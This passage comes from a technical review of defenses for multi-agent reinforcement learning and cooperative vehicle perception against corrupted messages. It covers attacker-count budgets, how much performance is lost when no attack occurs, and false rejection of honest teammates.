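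The formula is also inaccurate for small teams, because it treats each draw of a teammate as independent. With one attacker among five teammates, the formula puts the chance that a group of four contains no attacker at 41 percent. The actual chance is 20 percent, because only one of the five possible groups of four leaves out the attacker. The formula gives nine samplings for a 99 percent success rate, but at 20 percent each, they succeed only 87 percent of the time. Li and colleagues measured 89 percent. For groups of three with two attackers, the same correction predicts 86 percent, which matches their measurement. For a small team, it is easy to count the groups directly instead.

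### When the budget is wrong

In both methods, overestimating the number of attackers makes the team use fewer honest messages than it could. Underestimating it has quite different effects in the two methods.

Underestimating the number of attackers invalidates AME's guarantee. A team of nine configured for one attacker uses $k = 3$. If there are two, only 20 of the 56 three-message subsets contain no attacker's message, and attackers who coordinate could in principle control the outcome.

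In ROBOSAC, assuming too few attackers leads to more rejected groups, at least as long as the agreement test works. Suppose the vehicle assumes that 10 percent of its teammates are attackers and draws groups of four, but one of its five teammates is an attacker. Five samplings find the one honest group 67 percent of the time, and in the remaining third of frames the vehicle ignores all its teammates. With two attackers, there is no honest group of four, so the vehicle uses only its own view in every frame. Assuming too few attackers can therefore waste as much honest information as assuming too many, but it does so only under attack. An evaluator who measures only the performance lost when there are no attackers would always prefer the lowest assumed number.

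*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) works out a similar problem for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending updates to a server. Suppose $f$ of $n$ devices may send anything and the server assumes $\hat f$. If $\hat f < f$, performance can be arbitrarily poor. If $\hat f \ge f$, the smallest error coefficient that any method of combining the updates can guarantee is on the order of

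$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}.$$

With 20 devices and two attackers, the worst-case guarantee for combining model updates is 0.125 if the server correctly assumes two attackers, 0.29 if it assumes four and 0.8 if it assumes eight. If the server assumes four and there are none, it is 0.25. A worst-case guarantee of this kind can't be converted into reward or AP, but these values support the view that a moderate overestimate is safer than an underestimate if the attacker is strong.

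### Tests beyond the certified number

The harm from underestimating the number of attackers depends on whether real attackers come close to the worst case. Sun and colleagues tested AME against three attackers with $k = 2$, a setting that covers only two. It still did better than an undefended agent and one trained against attacks, both in FoodCollector and in a task where ten distributors share sales data to plan their stock. With three attackers in FoodCollector, 18 of the 28 message pairs contain a corrupted message, so the votes from the other ten could not have guaranteed the result on their own.

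A further experiment used an image task in which nine agents each see small patches of a handwritten digit and exchange learned messages to identify it. AME with $k = 2$ stayed accurate when six of the eight messages an agent received were random. Only one of the 28 possible pairs of messages was then fully honest, so the accuracy clearly didn't come from honest pairs outvoting the rest. A likelier explanation is that random messages don't all push toward the same wrong answer. The result is therefore little evidence of how AME would perform against six attackers who coordinate.

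Another test suggests that voting provides only part of the protection. Sun and colleagues had the agent in FoodCollector act on a single random pair, instead of voting over all 28, while two attackers were present. A random pair is free of attackers only 54 percent of the time. The agent did worse than with the full vote, but still much better than an undefended one. Training on small subsets apparently provides a good deal of robustness by itself, perhaps because the policy learns not to depend too much on any one message.

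The most useful experiment for measuring the loss varied $k$. In FoodCollector with discrete actions, a larger $k$ raised the reward when there was no attack but weakened the defense against two attackers. The other tasks showed a similar pattern. Sun and colleagues consider $k = 2$ a good balance. It is the largest value that satisfies the median condition for two attackers. Agents with a larger $k$ lost the guarantee but still resisted attacks better than the undefended baseline.

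Because AME with $k = N-1$ is the same as the undefended policy, a sweep from $k = 8$ down to $k = 1$ would show how much attack-free performance each step removes. Each value of $k$ needs a separately trained policy. The published sweep reports the reward of the one agent under attack, so an evaluator interested in the whole team would also have to measure the team's reward.

### Should the budget assume the worst?

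The main argument for a worst-case budget is that nobody knows which attack will come. A test can only show that a defense survived the attacks the evaluator tried, and a later attacker may find a better one. AME's guarantee on actions holds for any attack on up to $C$ messages, even if the attackers coordinate or know the policy. Sun and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that fewer than half of the messages are corrupted, because an attacker needs resources to take over each channel and is more likely to be noticed after taking over most of them. They add that hardware failures also usually affect a limited number of channels.

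The main argument against planning for the worst case is that the team loses honest information in every episode to prevent an attack that may be nearly impossible to carry out. Sun and colleagues call the worst case uncommon, since an attacker would have to coordinate its messages to win every subset they appear in, which takes more knowledge than attackers usually have. They suggest a larger $k$ when attack-free performance matters more than robustness. That seems sensible for a search team that loses some food when an attack succeeds, but less so for vehicles that might miss a pedestrian.

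*Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023), which introduced CroMAC, objects to count budgets for almost the opposite reason. It argues that defenses which assume a limited number of corrupted channels are less useful in complex settings, where more channels may be affected. A fixed count can thus be too high under ordinary conditions and too low during a large attack.

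Some defenses don't need an assumed number of attackers. Yu and colleagues' ADMAC weights each message by how reliable it seems, so an agent can fully use all its messages if they all seem reliable, but ADMAC has no guarantee like AME's.

Hu and colleagues' method, PASAC, does not require assuming an attacker share. The ego vehicle divides its teammates into two groups, combines each group's messages with its own, and checks whether the result agrees with what it sees alone. It accepts a group that passes and splits one that fails, until it has isolated the suspicious vehicles. If nobody attacks and the test makes no mistakes, the vehicle accepts all its teammates after two checks. With five teammates, PASAC needed 6.74 checks on average, against 7.06 for ROBOSAC even when ROBOSAC was given the true share. The advantage depends on the number of attackers, and when four of the five teammates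 were attackers, PASAC needed 8 checks and ROBOSAC needed 4.73.

PASAC still requires a trustworthy ego vehicle, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a blocked or faulty sensor could make it reject honest teammates. Their theoretical bound on the chance of a mistake is also less reassuring than they suggest. The bound is $(\alpha+\beta)\,m\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the test's error rates, $m$ is the number of attackers and $n$ is the number of agents. For $\alpha+\beta = 0.01$, ten attackers and 100 agents, they report about 2 percent, but the formula gives 70 percent. With no attackers the formula gives zero, even though the test can still reject honest groups by mistake, so it can't be used to estimate the performance lost when there are no attackers.

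Removing known attackers before voting is another way to lower the assumed number of attackers. Sun and colleagues calculate that with 30 agents and three attackers, AME can use $k = 5$, but if a filter first removes one attacker, it can use $k = 8$. Their proposed filter flags messages that would lead the agent to an action far from the median, but an honest message with unique information may also do this. If the filter removes an honest message instead of an attacker's, the largest permitted $k$ is still 5, and a team that uses 8 loses AME's guarantee as well as the honest message.

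### Probing from trusting to cautious

A defense can also estimate the number of attackers while it runs. Li and colleagues do this for ROBOSAC by first assuming there are no attackers and raising the estimate if needed. With five teammates, the vehicle first tests all five together. If their combined result agrees with its own view, it concludes there are no attackers and stops. Otherwise it tries groups of four, three, two and one, which correspond to attacker shares of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent.

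A success with three teammates doesn't prove that there are two attackers, since the vehicle may have been unlucky when it tried groups of four. The vehicle therefore stops testing smaller groups but keeps trying larger ones until it has used up the attempts that the sampling formula allows for each size. It may spread these attempts over several frames. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times for each share, with up to five samplings per frame.

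| True attacker share | Average estimate | Total samplings | Runs with a correct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 100% |
| 20% | 22% | 8.2 | 90% |
| 40% | 42% | 20.5 | 90% |
| 60% | 60% | 37.9 | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 59 | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 77 | 100% |

The errors appear to be overestimates. Nine correct estimates of 20 percent and one of 40 percent would average 22 percent, and the 42 percent average fits the same pattern. The small-team problem described above should produce about this error rate, because nine draws miss the only honest group of four about 13 percent of the time. When that happens, the vehicle counts an honest teammate as an attacker.

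The first row suggests that probing could recover most of the performance that ROBOSAC loses when there is no attack. A vehicle that assumes one attacker and always uses three teammates loses at least 3.3 AP without an attack, but one that correctly estimates zero can use all five. The evidence is thin because, with no attackers, the first test always involves the same five teammates, so ten repetitions on the same opening frame amount to one observation. An evaluator should start probing at many different frames, especially ones where teammates see a lot that the ego vehicle cannot, because a group without attackers is most likely to fail the test there.

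A correct estimate also doesn't guarantee that the vehicle uses every honest teammate. If it finds that one of its five teammates is an attacker and enters 20 percent into the formula with five samplings, it will look for groups of two, although four are honest.

Li and colleagues assume that the attacker share stays fixed, that the ego vehicle's view is reliable, and that an attack visibly changes the detector's output. They name the fixed share as a limitation. If an attacker behaves honestly during probing and starts lying later, the estimate will be too low.

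### Estimating the number from past checks

*All Vehicles Can Lie* drops the assumption that the ego vehicle is reliable. Its method, Pseudo-Random Bayesian Inference (PRBI), compares each frame's detections with those of the previous frame. The similarity was around 0.8 without an attack but rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack. PRBI raises an alarm when the similarity falls below 0.35.

After an alarm, PRBI divides the vehicles into two groups and checks each group's combined detections against the last good frame. Every vehicle in a group that passes gets one credit. With $n$ vehicles, $T$ rounds of checks and $\beta_i$ credits for vehicle $i$, the estimated number of attackers is

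$$m = \log_2\left(\frac{nT}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i}\right).$$

The formula comes from random grouping. If each of $k$ attackers has an even chance of being in a given group, the group contains none of them with probability about $2^{-k}$. The share of credits that vehicles earn should then be close to $2^{-k}$, and taking the logarithm recovers $k$.

In practice PRBI groups vehicles by how suspicious they are rather than at random. It rounds its estimate $m$ down, puts that many of the most suspicious vehicles in one group, and puts the rest in the other. If $m$ is too low, an attacker remains among the rest, so the check fails and $m$ rises. If $m$ is high enough and the suspicious group contains all the attackers, the rest pass the check and $m$ falls.

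Suppose two of five vehicles are attackers. PRBI starts with the most cautious assumption, $m = 4$, and tests one vehicle separately from the other four. If that vehicle is honest, it earns a credit and the estimate falls to 2.32. If both attackers are in the suspicious group in the next round, the other three vehicles pass and the estimate drops to 1.32. The suspicious group now has room for only one attacker, so the next two rounds produce no credits, and the estimate rises to 1.91 and then back to 2.32. The estimate keeps moving around the true number.

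PRBI decides which vehicles are attackers by using Bayes' rule to calculate each one's probability of being honest from its record of passed and failed checks. It stops when a statistical test finds that its recent estimates of the number of attackers have settled and the estimate matches the number of vehicles that have never passed a check. In tests with five vehicles, it took about two to four frames to stop at the main settings, but it converges much more slowly in larger teams.

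PRBI identified every attacker in these tests, but with two attackers among the five vehicles it also misclassified 6 percent of honest vehicles. Other settings of the statistical test gave between 4 and 11 percent. According to the paper, the estimate sometimes converges before every honest vehicle has passed a check. The mistake can last because, in the published algorithm, the vehicle stops testing its teammates once the estimate has converged and excludes the suspects from then on. It therefore also wouldn't notice if an accepted teammate later became an attacker.

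The method needs a correct first frame as the reference for the next one. It also assumes that the set of attackers stays the same and that at least one vehicle is honest. Every group that contains an attacker must fail the check, because the algorithm treats a single pass as evidence that a vehicle is honest. The paper argues that an attack too weak to fail the check does little damage. In its tests, PRBI still found all the attackers without excluding honest vehicles when they attacked only every third or fifth frame.

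PRBI uses every message until something triggers an alarm, so it could lose almost no performance when there are no attackers. The loss depends on how often the scene changes enough between frames to look like an attack, for example when a vehicle turns a corner or several teammates come into range at once. An attack-free test should include such moments and record the estimated number of attackers along with the team's score. Any estimate above zero in this test is a mistake, and the evaluator can check whether it led the vehicle to exclude honest teammates.

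## Measuring lost reward and win rate

The assumed number of attackers limits how many messages AME can combine in one vote, but we need experiments to measure how much reward the team loses because of that limit. Most of the evidence from reinforcement learning comes from four groups, and they disagree even about the same defense.

| Study | Tasks and team sizes | Measure | Results with no attack |
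|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | FoodCollector (9 agents), InventoryManager (10) | Reward of one agent | AME loses reward as $k$ shrinks |
| Yu and colleagues | Food Collector, Predator Prey, Treasure Hunt (5 each) | Time steps to completion | AME does badly, adversarial training slightly worse than no defense |
| Xue and colleagues | Predator Prey (3), Traffic Junction (up to 5 or 20), StarCraft (3 or 4) | Return, success rate, win rate | No defended run in the main results |
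| Ma and colleagues | Four tasks, each with two communication methods | Win rate | AME and DMAC slightly better in all eight cases, R-MACRL worse in six |

### AME in its original tests

Sun and colleagues trained nine agents for FoodCollector and ten for InventoryManager, their stock-planning task, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They compared AME at $k = 2$ with an undefended team and added a line for the average reward of an agent that receives no messages. An evaluator needs these three attack-free scores to calculate the share of the communication gain lost to the defense, but the rewards appear only in plots, so the share can't be calculated precisely.

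Rewards in FoodCollector are easy to convert into time. In each 200-step episode, an agent loses 0.5 points per step until it has eaten all its food, and another 1 whenever it touches poison. An agent that avoids the poison and finishes at step 60 scores −30, and losing 5 points of clean reward is equivalent to ten more steps of searching.

With no attacker, the single agent's reward in these plots should be a reasonable estimate of the team's average, because the agents share one policy and help one another only by sending messages.

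InventoryManager shows why voting can work well. At each step, 300 buyers each request a product from a randomly chosen distributor, and a distributor loses reward when its stock of three products doesn't match the demand it faces. The distributors tell one another what their customers requested. Since all the buyers follow the same demand distribution, every message is a noisy estimate of that distribution.

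A distributor sees about 30 buyers itself, 90 if it adds two messages and 300 if it adds all nine. If it estimates demand by simple averaging, adding all nine messages would cut the error of the estimate it makes alone by 68 percent, and adding two would cut it by 42 percent. Averaging the estimates from all 36 possible pairs of messages would cut it by 60 percent, so the ensemble recovers most of the accuracy lost by using only two messages at a time. AME uses the median instead of the average, which should behave similarly here.

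### The same defense in teams of five

Yu and colleagues tested AME on three tasks with five agents each. They trained five models with different seeds for every combination of task and method, and ran 500 test episodes per setting. Their undefended baseline was TarMAC, a method in which agents learn how much attention to pay to each message. They measured the average number of steps until every agent had finished or time ran out.

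Without attacks, AME performs poorly and adversarial training does slightly worse than TarMAC, though these results again appear only as plots. Other groups found small gains from adversarial training, so the researchers go too far in calling the loss from it inevitable.

Yu and colleagues also report no run without communication. They judged how much each task depends on messages by adding random noise to the messages and measuring how far TarMAC's performance fell. By this test, messages mattered most in Treasure Hunt, less in Food Collector and least in Predator Prey. A test that disrupts messages can't replace a comparison with a team trained without them, so readers can't calculate from these results what share of the communication gain AME lost.

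The value of $k$ is missing too. An agent in a team of five receives four messages. If one may be corrupted, AME's condition for continuous actions allows only $k = 1$:

$$\binom{3}{1} = 3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\binom{4}{1} = 2, \qquad \binom{3}{2} = 3 \not> \tfrac{1}{2}\binom{4}{2} = 3.$$

Half of the six pairs are honest, but the condition requires more than half. Because the actions in these tasks are discrete, the agent could also check how many votes the winning action gets at each step. That action would need two of four votes for $k = 1$, four of six for $k = 2$ and all four for $k = 3$. But the guarantee on reward requires both conditions, so again only $k = 1$ qualifies.

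Yu and colleagues don't report which $k$ they used. With $k = 1$, AME has a certificate against one attacker but can never combine two teammates' reports in a vote. With $k = 2$ or $k = 3$ it could combine them, and would probably lose less performance. Without knowing $k$, we can't tell how much of the reported loss a different setting would have avoided.

### When only one teammate knows

AME is based on the premise that honest messages "usually contain overlapping information", while Yu and colleagues attribute AME's poor results to facts that only one teammate holds. Together, the two papers suggest the hypothesis that subset voting loses little performance when teammates' messages overlap and a lot when they don't.

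The tasks fit this reasonably well. InventoryManager has almost complete overlap. Treasure Hunt has almost none, because each agent knows the location of its own treasure, which the others can't see. The agent can't collect that treasure itself, so it has to guide a teammate there. If each vote uses one message, the four votes may point toward four different treasures.

Food Collector lies in between. In the five-agent version, agents see food within a distance of 0.2 in a square field with sides of 1, so each can see about an eighth of the field. If an agent's four teammates stand at random positions and at least one of them sees the agent's food, there is an 81 percent chance that only one does, ignoring the edges of the field. With eight teammates and the same range, the chance would be 60 percent.

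Overlap can also build up over time in the nine-agent version. Sun and colleagues let each agent keep the latest message from every teammate, and teammates send a message when they see food of the receiver's color. If three teammates see the same food at different times, the receiver can hold all three reports at once.

The voting rule alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Each teammate's message appears in a share $k/(N-1)$ of the subsets, which is 25 percent both for nine agents with $k = 2$ and for five agents with $k = 1$. When only one teammate has the relevant information, its message therefore has equally little influence in both settings, but the settings could differ in how often this happens.

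Other differences between the studies might also be responsible. In Predator Prey and Treasure Hunt, agents learn what to say as well as how to act, and a sender may learn poorly if receivers ignore most of its messages during training. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, used fixed message formats in their main experiments. The two groups also used different learning algorithms.

The choice of measure also matters, because the same defense can look considerably worse by completion time than by average reward. An episode in Yu and colleagues' tests lasts until the slowest agent finishes, while a reward averaged over agents counts a delay to one of them only in part. Suppose voting gives each of five agents an independent 10 percent chance of missing an essential report and finishing late. On average, one agent in ten is late, but at least one is late in 41 percent of episodes.

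An experiment could separate these explanations by changing only how much teammates' messages overlap. In FoodCollector, the evaluator could have additional teammates report each food sighting. The copies add no information, so the undefended team's score should barely change. If overlap is the cause, AME's score should rise, because more of its votes would take each sighting into account.

| Teammates reporting the fact | Votes that include it: nine agents, $k = 2$ | Five agents, $k = 1$ | Five agents, $k = 2$ |
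|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 28 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| 2 | 13 of 28 | 2 of 4 | 5 of 6 |
| 3 | 18 of 28 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
| 4 | 22 of 28 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

With nine agents, the clean cost should drop most clearly between two and three witnesses, where informed votes become a majority. It could drop sooner if the uninformed votes are split among many actions. If the clean cost stays high with four witnesses, the hypothesis is probably wrong for this task. With five agents, the prediction depends on $k$, because a single witness already reaches half of the votes when $k = 2$.

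The best existing evidence for the hypothesis is the collapse of subset voting in Hallway, described earlier, where Song and colleagues kept the underlying communication method the same. But Hallway differs from their StarCraft map in many ways besides overlap, so this result doesn't replace the experiment.

Unique information also causes problems for defenses that don't vote. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ADMAC becomes less robust when messages are likely to contain unique information, because the receiver has little basis for judging whether such a message is reliable.

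CroMAC handles a lone witness differently. As *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* describes, a network turns each message into an estimate with a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$, and the agent combines them as

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_j \mu_j/\sigma_j^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}.$$

More precise estimates get more weight. If four messages have a variance of 1 and a fifth has a variance of 1/16, the fifth receives 80 percent of the weight, however much the others differ from it. This weighting could preserve a fact that voting would discard. It would be dangerous if an attacker could send anything, but CroMAC's certificate covers only changes of limited size.

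### Repairing messages

R-MACRL repairs suspicious messages instead of outvoting them, so it might lose less performance. Xue and colleagues tested it with three communication methods and five seeds. Their clearest figures come from Traffic Junction, where cars follow assigned routes and accelerate or brake to avoid collisions. One car is the attacker. The success rates below are percentages with 95 percent confidence intervals.

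| Run | Easy task, up to 5 cars | Hard task, up to 20 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defense | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 94.9 ± 0.2 |
| Attack, no defense | 87.2 ± 4.7 | 88.8 ± 7.3 |
| Attack, message filter on | 96.4 ± 1.4 | 93.2 ± 8.1 |

The defended team scored 3.5 points below the undefended clean score in the easy task and 1.7 points below it in the hard one. These shortfalls combine any remaining harm from the attacker with any damage the filter did to honest messages. In the hard task, the interval runs from 85 percent to above 100, so the true shortfall could be from zero to almost 10 points.

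Ma and colleagues supplied the missing attack-free run. Their explanation for R-MACRL's drop in StarCraft, from 81.2 to 80.9 percent, is plausible, because any message the filter alters when nobody attacks is a correct one. But a 0.3-point drop is weak evidence that the filter does any harm. At a win rate near 81 percent, each team would need roughly 137,000 independent episodes for a difference that small to exceed twice its standard error. At a similar win rate, a difference of 2.5 points, the largest loss Ma and colleagues found, would need about 2,000. Variation between training seeds would raise both numbers.

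The six losses in eight comparisons are only slightly more informative, since a fair coin would come up heads at least six times in eight tosses about 14 percent of the time.

A better way to isolate this loss is to run the filter on an unmodified policy, record at every step whether a repaired message changes the chosen action, and then replay the same starting positions with the filter off. This removes much of the chance variation and separates harmless alterations from those that lead to lost games.

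### Training with corrupted messages

DMAC's retraining against blocked channels raised the attack-free win rate in all eight of Ma and colleagues' comparisons. This may be because a team that has to work without the channel it relies on most finds other useful ways to communicate, which it can still use when the channel is restored.

*Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trained teams against attackers on every channel at once. A team of $N$ agents has $N(N-1)$ channels, so five agents have 20. To make learning manageable, the paper's method, MA3C, assigns one learned attacker to each sender. It also keeps a varied population of attackers so that the team doesn't adapt to just one. The attackers can change each message only by a limited amount, because the researchers consider it almost impossible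 to withstand unlimited changes on every channel.

With no attack, Yuan and colleagues report a score of 0.94 for MA3C on one version of Hallway. An undefended team can't score above 1, so MA3C lowered the score by at most 6 points. Subset voting lowered it by about 95 points in Song and colleagues' version. The versions and the underlying communication methods differ, so these results don't fairly rank the two defenses. MA3C's score does show that a defended team can perform well in Hallway when there is no attack. MA3C never has to discard a message, but it was built for small changes to messages, while AME was built for messages that an attacker replaces entirely.

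### Filters that slow or bias learning

Some teams communicate mainly while they learn. Each agent estimates the future reward from its actions, then averages its estimates with those of its neighbors in a communication network. A common defense is the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest incoming numbers before averaging the rest.

Trimming can remove honest agents' knowledge even when no attacker is present. Suppose five neighbors estimate the value of searching an area. Four have never found anything there and report 0, while one has found food and reports 10. If the agent drops the highest and lowest reports, it loses the 10 and the average of the rest is 0.

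*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that independent trimming can also make the shared estimate drift. Unfiltered averaging can give every agent's information the same total influence on the network, which keeps the network-wide average unchanged. When each agent trims independently, one may discard a message that its neighbor keeps, so some agents' experience counts for more than others'. Under attack, corrupted numbers within the accepted range add further bias, and the agents don't fully recover what they would have learned without an attack.

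In the proposed alternative, each agent relays what its neighbors sent, so the receiver gets copies of the same message by several routes and can check whether they agree. The receiver no longer has to judge whether the content is plausible, so an unusual message can pass if nobody altered it on the way. This avoids the conflict between protection and unique information when the attack is on communication links, but it wouldn't expose a compromised sender that sends everyone the same false message.

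Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, prove that a method of this kind reaches the optimal value estimates despite attacks on links. Earlier methods typically guaranteed only near-optimal estimates or needed restrictive assumptions. The proof requires a network with enough overlapping routes, and the paper gives a way to build such networks and an efficient test for whether a network qualifies. Relaying also adds traffic, so an evaluator who compares this method with trimming should give both the same network and bandwidth. The evaluator should also run each without an attack, since a proof that learning reaches the optimal values doesn't establish how quickly it does so.

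### When the defended team does better

ADMAC finished Predator Prey faster than TarMAC when nobody attacked, so the formula for clean cost gives a negative value for its defense. But besides the defense, which is a reliability estimator, ADMAC has a different policy network than TarMAC, one that adds up a separate set of action preferences for each message.

Yu and colleagues tested these parts separately. They compared TarMAC, the new network alone, the network with the estimator, and the network with a hypothetical estimator that classifies every message correctly. The new network alone did not reduce baseline performance, and they credit it with ADMAC's advantage in Predator Prey. The estimator provided most of the robustness.

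A better network can hide the loss caused by a defense. Suppose TarMAC takes 30 steps, the new network takes 26, and the new network with the estimator takes 28. The defended team is two steps faster than TarMAC but two steps slower than the same network without the estimator. The second comparison gives the clean performance loss, since a team that doesn't want the defense can still use the better network. It's also easy to run, because setting every reliability weight to 1 switches the estimator off without retraining.

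The estimator will tend to underrate honest messages when there is no attack, unless someone adjusts it for the difference from its training data. Altered messages made up two-thirds of that data according to the paper's main text and half according to its appendix, but without an attack no messages are altered. Recording the average weight on honest messages in an attack-free run would reveal this problem, and comparing that run with the one where all weights are 1 would show whether it lowers reward or win rate.

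The imaginary estimator perfectly predicts ADMAC's own labels. Those labels can mark an honest message as unreliable and a corrupted one as reliable, so the estimator is not the ideal defense defined earlier.

CroMAC allows a similarly clean comparison. During training, it penalizes the policy if a small disturbance to the agent's picture of the situation could make a worse action look better than the chosen one. This may teach the agent to prefer actions that depend less on messages. To get an undefended version for comparison, the evaluator sets the size of the disturbance to zero, which removes the penalty, and trains the same network again.

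Extra training can mislead in the same way as a better network. In InventoryManager, Sun and colleagues trained the undefended agents for 10,000 episodes. The adversarially trained agents had the same 10,000 episodes plus five rounds of 1,000, or 50 percent more training. If they had performed better than the undefended agents without an attack, the extra training alone might have explained it. A fair control would give the undefended agents another 5,000 episodes of ordinary training.

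This may be relevant to the results from Ma and colleagues. AME and DMAC, which raised the win rate, both train the policy in a new way. R-MACRL, which usually lowered it, adds a filter to a finished policy in the design by Xue and colleagues. More or better training would produce this pattern, but so would a real benefit from learning with missing messages. If the eight comparisons for AME and DMAC were independent, luck alone would produce eight gains only 1 time in 256. But both defenses were compared with the same undefended teams, and if those teams had stopped training too early, both would look good for the same reason.

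Sometimes the apparent benefit is just noise. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) studies attacks on what agents see instead of on their messages, but its results illustrate the problem. Four agents had to reach their goals on an eight-by-eight grid, with 30 episodes per attack setting. With no attack, the undefended team succeeded 95.8 percent of the time and an adversarially trained one 96.7 percent. Those percentages match 115 and 116 successes out of 120, the total if each agent is counted once per episode. If successes were counted that way, the defended team's advantage is a single agent reaching its goal in a single episode.

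The same experiments also covered defenses applied only after training. These had the strongest certificates of any method tested, but their success rate without attacks fell by more than 35 percentage points, to below 60 percent.

A defense that only detects attackers does not reduce the team's reward until the team acts on its warnings. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) looks for corrupted agents among 25 or 100 simulated traffic signals by examining their behavior and how much trust the learned communication network assigns them. When a tenth of the agents in the 100-signal network were corrupted, the method ranked the corrupted agent as more suspicious in about 98 percent of random pairs of one corrupted and one honest agent. To turn that ranking into a defense, someone has to choose a cutoff and decide what to do with the flagged signals. Murimi therefore argues for reporting coordination,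 detection and mitigation separately.

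## Measuring lost perception accuracy and wrongly rejected vehicles

Studies of connected vehicles usually measure a defense by the ego vehicle's average precision (AP) and the false rejection rate, which these papers often call the false positive rate. An evaluator needs both because rejecting one honest vehicle can lower AP far more than rejecting another.

Suppose ten cars are near an intersection. The ego vehicle and two of its teammates see the same eight, and only a third teammate sees the other two. If the defense wrongly rejects one of the first two teammates, the team still finds all ten cars, but if it wrongly rejects the third, the team finds only eight. Either mistake adds one to the number of wrongly rejected vehicles.

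*Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how much accuracy is lost when one honest vehicle is excluded from every frame of OPV2V, a simulated driving dataset. With no attack, AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell by 4.83 to 10.61 points, depending on the detector and on how the vehicles combined their data.

A short formula shows what the false rejection rate leaves out. Let $f$ be 1 if the defense rejects an honest vehicle and 0 if it doesn't, and let $v$ be the AP that the vehicle adds. The average loss per honest vehicle is

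$$\mathbb{E}[fv] = \mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[v] + \mathrm{Cov}(f,v).$$

The false rejection rate is $\mathbb{E}[f]$, so it says nothing about the covariance. Suppose one honest vehicle in ten has a unique view worth 11 points and the other nine add 1 point each. A defense that flags a random 10 percent of vehicles loses 0.2 points per vehicle on average. One that flags exactly the vehicles with unique views loses 1.1 points at the same false rejection rate. (This treats the losses as additive, which is only roughly true, since two rejected vehicles may have seen the same object.)

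The covariance is probably positive in practice, because the most useful messages are also the hardest to check. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a "verification asymmetry" in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*.

AP alone hardly changes when honest teammates are rejected if the test scenes contain mostly overlapping views. The false rejection rate partly indicates this problem. It also helps to record, for each wrongly rejected vehicle, how many real objects no accepted vehicle detected.

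### False flags in the SABER experiment

The SABER experiment, also by Liu and colleagues, gives the most detailed comparison of false flags. It uses 688 cases from OPV2V scenes with three to five vehicles. The attacker hides real objects (removal) in 341 cases and invents objects (spoofing) in the other 347. Each case has ten frames without an attack, followed by ten frames with one. The researchers counted false flags in the last frame before the attack and detections in the last frame of the attack.

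Besides ROBOSAC and SABER, they tested MATE, which keeps a running estimate of each sender's reliability, and LUCIA, which gives less weight to senders whose feature maps conflict with the others'. The table covers the cases where vehicles share feature maps and the attacker tries to hide one object. The PGD and data fabrication attacks change the message mainly around that object, while the SOMBRA attack changes the whole map.

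| Defense | Honest vehicles flagged before the attack | Attackers flagged: PGD | Data fabrication | SOMBRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | 27.86% | 76.83% | 94.72% | 97.07% |
| LUCIA | 27.49% | 31.09% | 30.01% | 90.91% |
| ROBOSAC | 2.93% | 3.81% | 3.89% | 4.84% |
| SABER | 1.27% | 48.68% | 85.92% | 85.92% |

ROBOSAC has a low false rejection rate because it flags very few vehicles. It caught under 6 percent of these attackers, even when they targeted three objects. In the last frame of the single-object PGD attack, it flagged 3.81 percent of attackers and 3.47 percent of honest vehicles, so a flag barely helped distinguish the two. ROBOSAC compares whole sets of boxes, and one missing box barely changes the match.

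The counting rule also overstates how well ROBOSAC keeps honest messages. In this experiment, ROBOSAC sampled all teammates but one, and a teammate left out of every sample didn't count as flagged. In a three-vehicle scene, the ego vehicle therefore uses one teammate and ignores the other, even if nothing is flagged. Across the removal cases, this leaves about 39 percent of honest teammates unused before any attack. The rule also understates ROBOSAC's protection, because it doesn't count leaving out the attacker as a success.

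LUCIA's false rejection rate of 27.49 percent may result from scoring vehicles relative to one another. The removal scenes have 3.6 vehicles on average, and a defense that flagged exactly one vehicle in each would flag 26 to 29 percent, depending on how we weight the scenes. If LUCIA measures each vehicle's disagreement against the largest in the group, one vehicle always scores worst, even when all are honest. This would also explain why the false rejection rate fell to 3.27 percent under SOMBRA, when the attacker scored worst.

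SABER has the best balance in the table, although it missed half of the PGD attackers. That figure slightly overstates its weakness, because failed attempts still count as attacks, and PGD hid the object in only 64 percent of the cases the researchers could check.

There are reasons for caution about the size of SABER's advantage. SABER's developers ran the comparison and used one fixed trust threshold for each defense, flagging vehicles below 0.8 for MATE and below 0.1 for LUCIA and SABER. The 688 cases also overlap, because they are 30-frame windows that start every ten frames, and some reuse the same scene with different attackers or spoofing positions. They therefore carry less information than 688 independent cases would.

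A defense can also perform very differently in another group's tests. In *GLST*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that their trust-weighting method of the same name raised AP under the Pretend Benign attack from 0.37 to 0.82. Lin and colleagues, who invented that attack, tested GLST with a different fusion network and found that it raised AP only from 0.53 to 0.59. The different networks may explain much of the gap, but an evaluator shouldn't assume a published detection rate will carry over to another system.

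### Choosing a threshold

Most trust estimators can detect more attackers if they also flag more honest vehicles. Liu and colleagues showed this by increasing the penalty MATE applies to negative evidence. In the cases below, vehicles share lists of detected objects, and the attacker adds a fake object to its list.

| MATE's penalty | Attackers flagged | Honest vehicles flagged before the attack | Honest vehicles flagged at the end of the attack |
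|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.36% | 22.25% | 10.13% |
| Doubled | 23.05% | 24.77% | 18.86% |
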